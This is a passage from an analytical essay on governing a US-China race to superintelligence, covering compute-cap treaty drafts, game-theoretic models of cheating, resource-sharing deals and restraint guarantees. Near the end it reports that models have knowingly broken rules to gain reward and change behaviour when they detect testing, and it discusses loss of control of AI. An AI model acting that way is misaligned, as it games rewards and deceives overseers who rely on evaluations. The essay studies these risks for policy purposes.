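| Operations used in training | Rule |
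|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The ban would have covered models that companies had built by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

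To prevent secret training, the draft covers any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters to declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

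A cap on computing power alone would soon become too loose, because researchers keep finding better methods. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, which governments would enforce with interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, but concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

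An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. Each could veto any decision. Other countries could join if they had enough bargaining power to negotiate a place. Meanwhile, the two members could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, and countries that refused to sign would lose access to AI chips. A hospital in India that wanted to train a medium-sized model might have to wait for signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the Council's technical staff had exempted medical work.

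The vetoes would also protect the United States and China from short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites, because these need the Council's agreement. Scher and colleagues rely instead on permanent access to declared sites and on the two governments' own intelligence services. The draft also keeps the veto over punishment, which Baruch had wanted to remove in 1946. A government with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore depend on each country's ability to act against the other.

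The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it worked on superintelligence. These are severe terms, but a great power that had decided to race to superintelligence would hardly hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its bomb. They suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

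### Who might regret the freeze

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The treaty might still preserve part of that lead for a while, because companies could keep using their existing models and nobody could lawfully train a new one above the cap. A country whose best model was slightly worse at signing would have to keep using it unless it could copy or steal a better one.

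The United States would have more reason to regret the treaty if China overtook it in areas the treaty did not cover. China's economy could grow through ordinary manufacturing, and its army could grow with it. The United States would then have given up the technology in which it led, while China would have given up much less. The American veto would be some compensation, because China could not lawfully raise the cap whenever it suited.

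China might regret signing if its chipmakers eventually caught up, because it would then have the means to lead but need American consent to use them. Whichever state expected to win a renewed race would want looser limits, and the other would want to keep the freeze. The veto would therefore protect the declining state only as long as the stronger one obeyed the treaty. Powell described the same problem with promises in general.

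Countries outside the Council have the least to lose at first, since they have no lead to give up and would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. But some of them would become much stronger over several decades, and would then resemble India in the Security Council, except that they would face two vetoes instead of five. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would accept restrictions on its most valuable industry without a formal say in them.

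### Deciding when the limits should end

Finke studied how states might relax such limits and found little guidance in eight earlier agreements, including the naval treaty of 1922 and the ozone treaties. The agreements describe how a dissatisfied state can leave, but none contains specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

Finke judged possible conditions for raising a cap on computing power by four criteria, in descending order of importance: how accurately a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, how much sovereignty it leaves to states, how easily states can verify it, and whether it has worked before.

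| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
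| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Interested parties could also manipulate some of these. A company that expected the limits to lapse on a known date could spend the year before preparing to train. A state that wanted to keep the limits could provoke an AI incident or refuse to join the global project.

Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on cuts. Unlike in that convention, the limits in this treaty would apply from the start.

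A declining state should look closely at what happens if the talks fail. Intelsat's interim terms would have continued, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would also continue by default. Under Finke's plan an extension needs agreement, so a state that wanted to race could end the treaty by refusing. That state would probably be the one whose position had improved most in the five years. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of the parties approve the next phase, which would prevent one minor member from ending the treaty but would not help if the United States or China refused.

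Any party could also leave early on four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to compete, it would still need a data centre, so the signatories could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no country outside the treaty could catch up.

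The same four months look different to a state that fears another signatory.

Suppose that AI capability doubles every 3.6 months and that a state begins to race on the day it gives notice. With four months' notice, its capability will have slightly more than doubled (4 ÷ 3.6 = 1.1 doublings) by the time it is legally free. Twelve months' notice would allow 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase.

The illustration treats METR's measure of task length as a measure of general capability, which it is not. It also assumes that the leaver breaks the treaty during the notice period and that nobody responds. A longer notice period would help the other members if inspectors kept working and the members could see the leaver's preparations, as the two-year period in the naval treaty helped Japan's rivals. Otherwise, it would give the leaver a longer head start.

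### How much the first cheat could gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider how AI chips might help enforce such a treaty. Each chip would carry a small extra processor, protected by tamper-resistant casing, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work. If two governments did not trust each other's engineers, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would stop working whenever the two processors disagreed.

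Aarne and Petrie also built a simple model of when two states would keep an agreement. Staying in the treaty is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, the other soon does too, and a race begins. The race may end in a catastrophe, such as a great war or AI that nobody controls, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side wins a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it can get its way against all others and keep that position. The loser gets 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe, and p the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay if

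W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With the paper's example values, where winning is worth W = 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is d = 0.1, cheating is deterred as long as the probability of winning, p, is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, p must be below 0.56. If the race is dangerous enough, cheating is deterred whatever the odds of winning. When W is 1.5, this happens once the chance of catastrophe is above one-third.

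An agreement is most stable when the first government to cheat gains as little as possible. Aarne and Petrie therefore prefer chips that only report what they are doing. If one government cheats and the reports stop, the other can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted. Chips that enforce the rules themselves would make open cheating much harder, but a government that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. It could also refuse to release those chips, because changing the rules would need signatures from the main parties.

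Chips that only report violations, rather than enforce the rules, also have drawbacks. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would have large stocks of chips ready for a sudden race, which could be more dangerous than if there had been no pause. A declining state might still prefer chips that enforce the rules, because others would need its signature for every change, giving it a veto built into the hardware. It would gradually lose that protection if its rival could build new chips without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that breaking the rules for a few hours was not a plausible way to win outright. If it became plausible, chips that only report would be too slow a safeguard.

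The model can also show why a leader may refuse to sign. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. At the example values, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal treaty. The race is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so the laggard could offer a concession worth more than 0.08 and both would still be better off than in a race. The leader would also prefer an equal treaty if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent.

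Aarne and Petrie assume that the treaty preserves the balance of power, so its value stays at 1. A state losing power for other reasons would value the treaty less each year. If the value fell to 0.8, the state would cheat once its chance of winning passed 0.59, rather than 0.74 at a value of 1. An AI treaty could therefore become unstable without any change in AI. The model probably also makes treaties look safer than they are, because it treats defeat as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than go extinct, which makes racing more tempting.

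### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the leading state does not do better by racing to build superintelligence. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. People who want the United States to race usually assume the same, but Katzke and Futerman argue that these two assumptions make the race too dangerous to enter.

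If China understood that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the danger, could not detect the project or thought it could win the race itself. A finished system able to defeat the Chinese army would also threaten Americans if they lost control of it, and rushing the project would make loss of control more likely. Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

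Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. They value mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual race at 1. If a state racing alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0, restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will also hold back. Imperfect inspection could provide that much confidence.

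The result depends heavily on how bad winning would be. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would need to be at least 50 per cent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would disappear. Cheating can be advantageous in Aarne and Petrie's model because they value winning above the treaty and subtract the risk of catastrophe separately.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a well-informed government would build superintelligence. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could lower the chance that China builds one, and they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary commercial AI. That is harder to believe now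 than in 2024, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence now earn their money from general-purpose models, so inspectors would have to look inside their main commercial product.

The argument is also weaker if AI gives a state its advantage gradually. There may then be no single moment at which a rival must attack or surrender, and no obvious reason for the leading state to fear its own success. The leading state could keep putting off signing the treaty.

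### What governments have agreed

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain in the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* why neither the United States nor China was ready to sign a binding treaty in March. The United States has most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees little reason to accept foreign limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require almost exactly this access, since a government would have to show inspectors the training code and data for a medium-sized model and hand over the finished model on request.

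Other governments are not pressing hard for limits either. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many developing countries care more about access to AI, while Britain and the European Union worry about growth. The researchers expect rapid progress only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl accident led to new rules on nuclear safety, and they recommend preparing treaty texts in advance. But nobody can choose when a crisis comes, and a state that waited for one might have less to bargain with by then.

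After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls the November dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

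Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a general agreement on safety. Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that American companies still had to keep their lead. A leading state gives up little under such a rule, because it restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies free to improve it.

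The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These let countries without leading AI developers voice their views, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology. Neither limits the size of training runs or gives inspectors access to data centres.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Export controls can slow a rising state without its consent, so they are both an alternative to a treaty and leverage in negotiating one. But they may make a later treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want to track new chips through the few companies that now make them, while AsiaOne reports that China is ordering few of the American chips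 it is still allowed to buy and is trying to build its own supply.

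## Guarantees from a state that may win the AI race

If governments do not agree to halt work on superintelligence, one of them may build it well before the others and be able to dictate terms. States that expect to lose could try to agree on how to divide the gains while the result is still uncertain. They could also ask the leading state to give up some of its ability to use its lead against them.

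Other states fear that the leading state would gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate them indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that AI might provide such an advantage through new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks or very skilful propaganda. But gaining one may not be possible, because the state would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear.

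*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) presents differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. One contributor, James Fearon, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That warning against confidence is fair, but it applies equally to predictions that superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power.

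### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explained why people with opposed interests might still agree on rules. If a rule is general and will last a long time, nobody can easily tell how it will affect them, so each has reason to choose one that would be tolerable from any position. They called this uncertainty about the future a "veil of uncertainty". Unlike people behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who do not know who they are, people behind this veil are unsure only about their future. The political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to negotiations between governments.

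This seems to contradict Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what governments can foresee, because they have more reason to fight over a permanent rule when they can already tell who will gain from it.

Dafoe (2018) suggested in *AI Governance* that the same uncertainty might help countries share the wealth AI creates. Nobody yet knows who will hold that wealth, people care less about distant gains than present ones, and extra money matters less to someone already rich. Countries may therefore be able to commit today to a redistribution that the eventual owners would resist.

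Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops this idea in far more detail. It predicts an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and progress keeps accelerating. In its main example, the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win everything. They have to agree before they know, just as a homeowner has to buy fire insurance before the house burns down.

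### The price of an even split

Suppose the winner of the race takes everything, the loser gets nothing, and each state values a share s of the total at √s, so the first half is worth more to it than the second. Everything is then worth 1, and an equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. For a state with probability p of winning, the race has an expected value of p, so the state prefers an equal split if p is below 71 per cent. Both states prefer the split if each has a chance of winning between 29 and 71 per cent.

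If a state instead values shares in proportion to their size, half is worth 0.5 to it, and it accepts an equal split only if its chance of winning is at most 50 per cent. If both states value shares this way, the one with the better odds always refuses.

A leader with more than a 71 per cent chance of winning may still accept an unequal split. If each state values a share at its square root, the leader needs a share of at least p², where p is its chance of winning, and its rival needs at least (1 − p)².

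| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

If the two states divide what is left evenly, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning. A leader with an 80 per cent chance gets 64 + 16 = 80 per cent of the total, and no longer risks getting nothing.

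Forethought assumes that states care even less about additional gains. In its example, the winner controls 10,000 units of resources, the loser keeps 1, and each state values a tenfold increase equally wherever it starts. An even chance of winning is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, and a state will accept half of the total unless its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on how much the loser keeps, and would fall to about 85 per cent if the loser could expect 100 units.

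Waiting reduces what the two sides can gain from a deal. Suppose they have equal chances of winning today, but by next year one of them will have an 80 per cent chance, and neither knows which. The amount left to bargain over will fall from 50 to 32 per cent of the total, whoever is ahead. Forethought shows that under its assumptions the expected gain from a deal always shrinks with time, even if one side is already ahead. The leader may want to wait for better terms, but the other side can offer it enough to sign now.

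These calculations assume that the two governments agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 per cent of the total, and no division can satisfy both. Such overconfidence is fairly likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and that tests of AI are often inaccurate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that many influential people in China doubt that the present type of AI model will lead to superintelligence. A government that expects no one to win has little reason to seek protection against losing.

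### Other bets and their dangers

Forethought also considers deals that depend on how much wealth there will be, with private individuals as examples. Suppose two people will each have 100 units if AI makes society rich and 10 if it does not, with equal chances. One is cautious, while the other cares only about the average. The cautious person agrees to pay the other 30 in the rich case and receive 8 in the poor one. The other person's average rises from 55 to 66. The cautious person now gets 70 or 18, which by Forethought's calculation is as good as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6 without the deal.

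People could also bet on moral or theoretical questions. For example, someone who would be far more motivated to do good if objective moral truths existed could agree to receive money if an AI arbiter concluded that they exist, and to pay if it concluded that they don't. Two governments seem unlikely to stake much on such a bet.

The main objection to all early deals is that people would make them before understanding what they were giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A mistake about AI could be harder to recover from if people can no longer earn much by working.

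Forethought therefore suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand a deal, limiting how much they can commit, and letting a court or a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. These protections suit individuals better than states, because a government can understand a treaty and still sign away something its citizens, or their children, would have wanted to keep.

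Forethought's general argument for such deals is that they benefit everyone who signs and hurt nobody else, but this is doubtful for its main example. If the United States and China divided most future resources between them, India and Brazil would have good reason to object.

### When the winner has to pay

Uncertainty about which state will win may help two states to sign a deal, but the winner will know it has won by the time it has to share the gains. With the square-root values, keeping everything is worth 1 to the winner and handing over half is worth 0.71, so the penalty for breaking the deal must be worth more than 0.29. This is a severe form of the commitment problem, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation.

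Members of a trade court have a better reason to keep their word than a state that wins a race to superintelligence. They may lose one dispute and win the next, but the race might produce a winner only once.

A smaller promise would be easier to keep. Suppose the winner owes the loser only a tenth of the total. The winner keeps a share worth 0.95, and the loser receives one worth 0.32. If both states are equally likely to win, the deal is worth 0.63 to each in advance, compared with 0.50 for the race and 0.71 for an equal split. It provides nearly two-thirds of the gain from an equal split, but the penalty needed to enforce it falls from 0.29 to 0.05. The leader would sign it even if its chance of winning were as high as 86 per cent. This only works if the loser values a small share far more than nothing, as a state that feared for its survival probably would.

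The promise can be worth having even if the winner might break it. If signing changes nothing else, a state with even odds of winning gains from any chance that the winner will keep it. But a state that trusts the deal may relax its own efforts. If that cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent, an equal split is worth signing only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the winner will honour it.

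Forethought suggests that the two states could grow in proportion, so that neither has to fulfil its promises all at once. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations before they became decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited defences so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation. Proportional growth would work only if each state could see what the other was building and no single violation could decide the contest. In 2018, Dafoe thought that compliance was harder to verify in AI than in other fields and that states would risk more if a partner cheated, though he hoped that technical research might help.

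The states could also limit the deal to resources they expect to use within, say, twenty years, and then negotiate again. This would reduce the harm from a bad bargain, but both might race to improve their positions before the next round.

### Restraint by a state already ahead

Patell and Guest consider a harder situation, in which the United States may obtain powerful AI well before anyone else. They ask how it could convince rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten rivals' survival. They argue that this restraint serves American interests, because a frightened rival might attack first.

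They see two main obstacles. One is that the United States would gain so much power that today's promises and penalties might no longer matter. The other is that its intentions could change if voters elected a new president or if an existing leader became more aggressive once domination was possible.

They apply four kinds of costly signal from international relations theory. These signals are meant to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it.

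| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | No |
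| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers them by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | Only if the assets are worth more than domination |

The troops and the base come from research on how states show that they are willing to fight, and they work less well as proof of restraint. Suppose domination is worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 4 in a preventive war. The restrained government will give up as much as 4 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one will give up as much as 14, because peace also gives it time to gain the advantage it needs to dominate. An aggressive government will therefore make any sacrifice it can't recover that a restrained one would make, so rivals learn nothing from it.

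Tying hands would work in this example if breaking the promise carried a penalty of at least 10. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment could be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited.

In their model, a rival holds back from war only if the chance that the United States will turn aggressive is at most c/V, where c is what the rival would lose by going to war and V is what it would lose by being dominated. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a chance of up to 30 per cent.

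This helps explain why restraint is easier when rivals are uncertain. A rival might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use the advantage to dominate. The combined chance is 10 per cent, well below the limit. The United States would only need to keep the rival's estimate from rising too far, not prove its good intentions. Guarantees might not have to be permanent if rivals expect to catch up.

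### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest propose a package of modest measures and think none would be enough alone. The United States could keep up regular talks with its rivals, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.

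Congress could also demand a larger role in decisions to use force. The wording would matter. An earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-controlled weapons might meet neither condition. Advertising such reforms is risky because new rules for AI weapons might lead rivals to think the weapons are nearly ready.

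A stronger approach, which they call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option of attack. The United States might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that refused to do so even if the government ordered it. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear from American AI, but the obstacles are large. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret models. Even a model that refused all military work might help with research that had military uses, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

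### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three further mechanisms as speculative and far outside normal national security policy. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

Escrow depends least on new technology. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which the United States could leave in another country indefinitely and still use remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after an attack. But in the example above, the chips would have to be worth more than 10, and a loss that seems enormous now might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike its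 rival and the host at the same time.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would need attack-detection software that neither side could fool, because the United States might want to make its own shields fire first and its rival might want to keep them locked. Shields would also have to make up most of the American arsenal, or rivals would worry about the rest. A simpler version would disable a missile when it entered certain airspace. This is much closer to existing technology, because the missile would only have to detect its own location.

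Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The legal precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Governments had to carry out those sanctions, but this mechanism would have to act on its own against the state that hosted it. A false alarm could cripple the country's defences, and a rival would have an incentive to cause one. The United States could also build new systems without the mechanism.

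Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them, reassuring them would be very difficult, though it might be possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They expect restraint to work better with rivals that have realistic doubts, and claim only that it deserves comparison with other strategies. This seems right, but it means that the guarantees are weakest when rivals need them most, because doubts about whether the United States could get a decisive advantage would fade as it came closer to having one.

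### AI as the enforcer

Advanced AI might supply the enforcement that treaties between great powers have always lacked. Two countries could design their automated armies to refuse orders that broke a treaty, and let each other check the design. They could also build a separate AI system to police the agreement.

Forethought even suggests a jointly built, AI-controlled military that could defeat whichever country broke the deal. A human force that strong would itself be worth capturing, but Forethought hopes that an AI force could be tamper-proof and that both countries could verify its motives. It also suggests merging some government functions, as members of the European Union did, so that each country would depend on the other. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not.

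Present AI systems give some reason to doubt that an AI enforcer would be reliable. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which models knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and report that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. An enforcer might therefore pass every inspection and still fail when it had to enforce the deal. Timing is another problem, because the best time to sign a deal is early, while the parties have similar chances of winning, and any AI enforcer would then be new and untested. If the parties wait until they trust the enforcer, one of them may already be too far ahead to want a deal.

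An enforcer that worked could also be dangerous, because it might hold both countries to a deal they had both come to regret. Governments can correct a bad treaty by agreeing to ignore it, but a machine immune to pressure from its makers might prevent this.

The parties could reduce this danger by adding an end date or allowing amendments by mutual consent, but either would weaken the guarantee. An end date helps whichever state is stronger when it arrives, and a dominant state might be able to force the other to consent. Forethought suggests letting a future AI model cancel a deal that was clearly misjudged given what the parties could have known when they signed. Under that test, a state could not escape merely because it had won and no longer wanted to honor the deal. But the two countries would have to agree on the model, and whichever had more influence over it could use it to get out.

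A better compromise might be to make only a small part of the deal permanent. Judging by the earlier figures, a guaranteed tenth would provide much of the insurance. The two countries could leave the rest open to renegotiation and correct any mistakes in it later.

### Would fear of losing lead to war?

The case for guarantees is stronger if a state would otherwise attack out of fear of losing the race, as Katzke and Futerman warned it might.

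Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AI race: the United States might lose, humanity might lose control of AI, and the race might lead to war. They give several reasons to doubt that fear of losing would cause a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Either country seems unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop work that looks harmless.

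But Rendall and colleagues do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to race ahead and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues criticize him for seeming to assume that China would not attack before the United States succeeded. They also see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, but fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

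Researchers at RAND are more sceptical about preventive war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge its probability low in absolute terms. Mazarr argues against a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which great powers would deter each other from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage or attack the project. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also would not know when to attack, because superintelligence would emerge in many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others.

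In February, Mazarr wrote that he expected a gradual transition. METR's finding this autumn that AI research has sped up weakens that expectation. Progress may still be uneven, as he argued, and attacking hundreds of sites is no easier than it was.

Under the c/V rule from Patell and Guest's model, both sides of this dispute could be partly right. Suppose a country would lose 90 units in a nuclear war and 100 if a rival dominated it. It would attack only if it thought domination was at least 90 per cent likely, and if the attack had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival, it would never be worthwhile. Cyber sabotage that worked half the time and led to a loss of 5 would be worthwhile once the chance of domination passed 10 per cent. Fear of losing the race may therefore lead to sabotage long before open war, and the greater danger may be that sabotage escalates.

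Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leading state would then be the attacker, as some American generals wanted the United States to be while it alone had the atomic bomb. Patell and Guest's restraint would not clearly cover this case, because a limited strike on a rival's data centres need not threaten the rival's survival. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

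Mazarr therefore relies mainly on making such attacks less rewarding. Countries would disperse, conceal and defend their AI facilities and prepare to keep working through disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience has a great advantage over a guarantee because a state can pursue it without trusting its rival. But hiding data centres from an enemy also makes them harder for treaty inspectors to find, so preparing to survive a race could make it harder to agree to end one.
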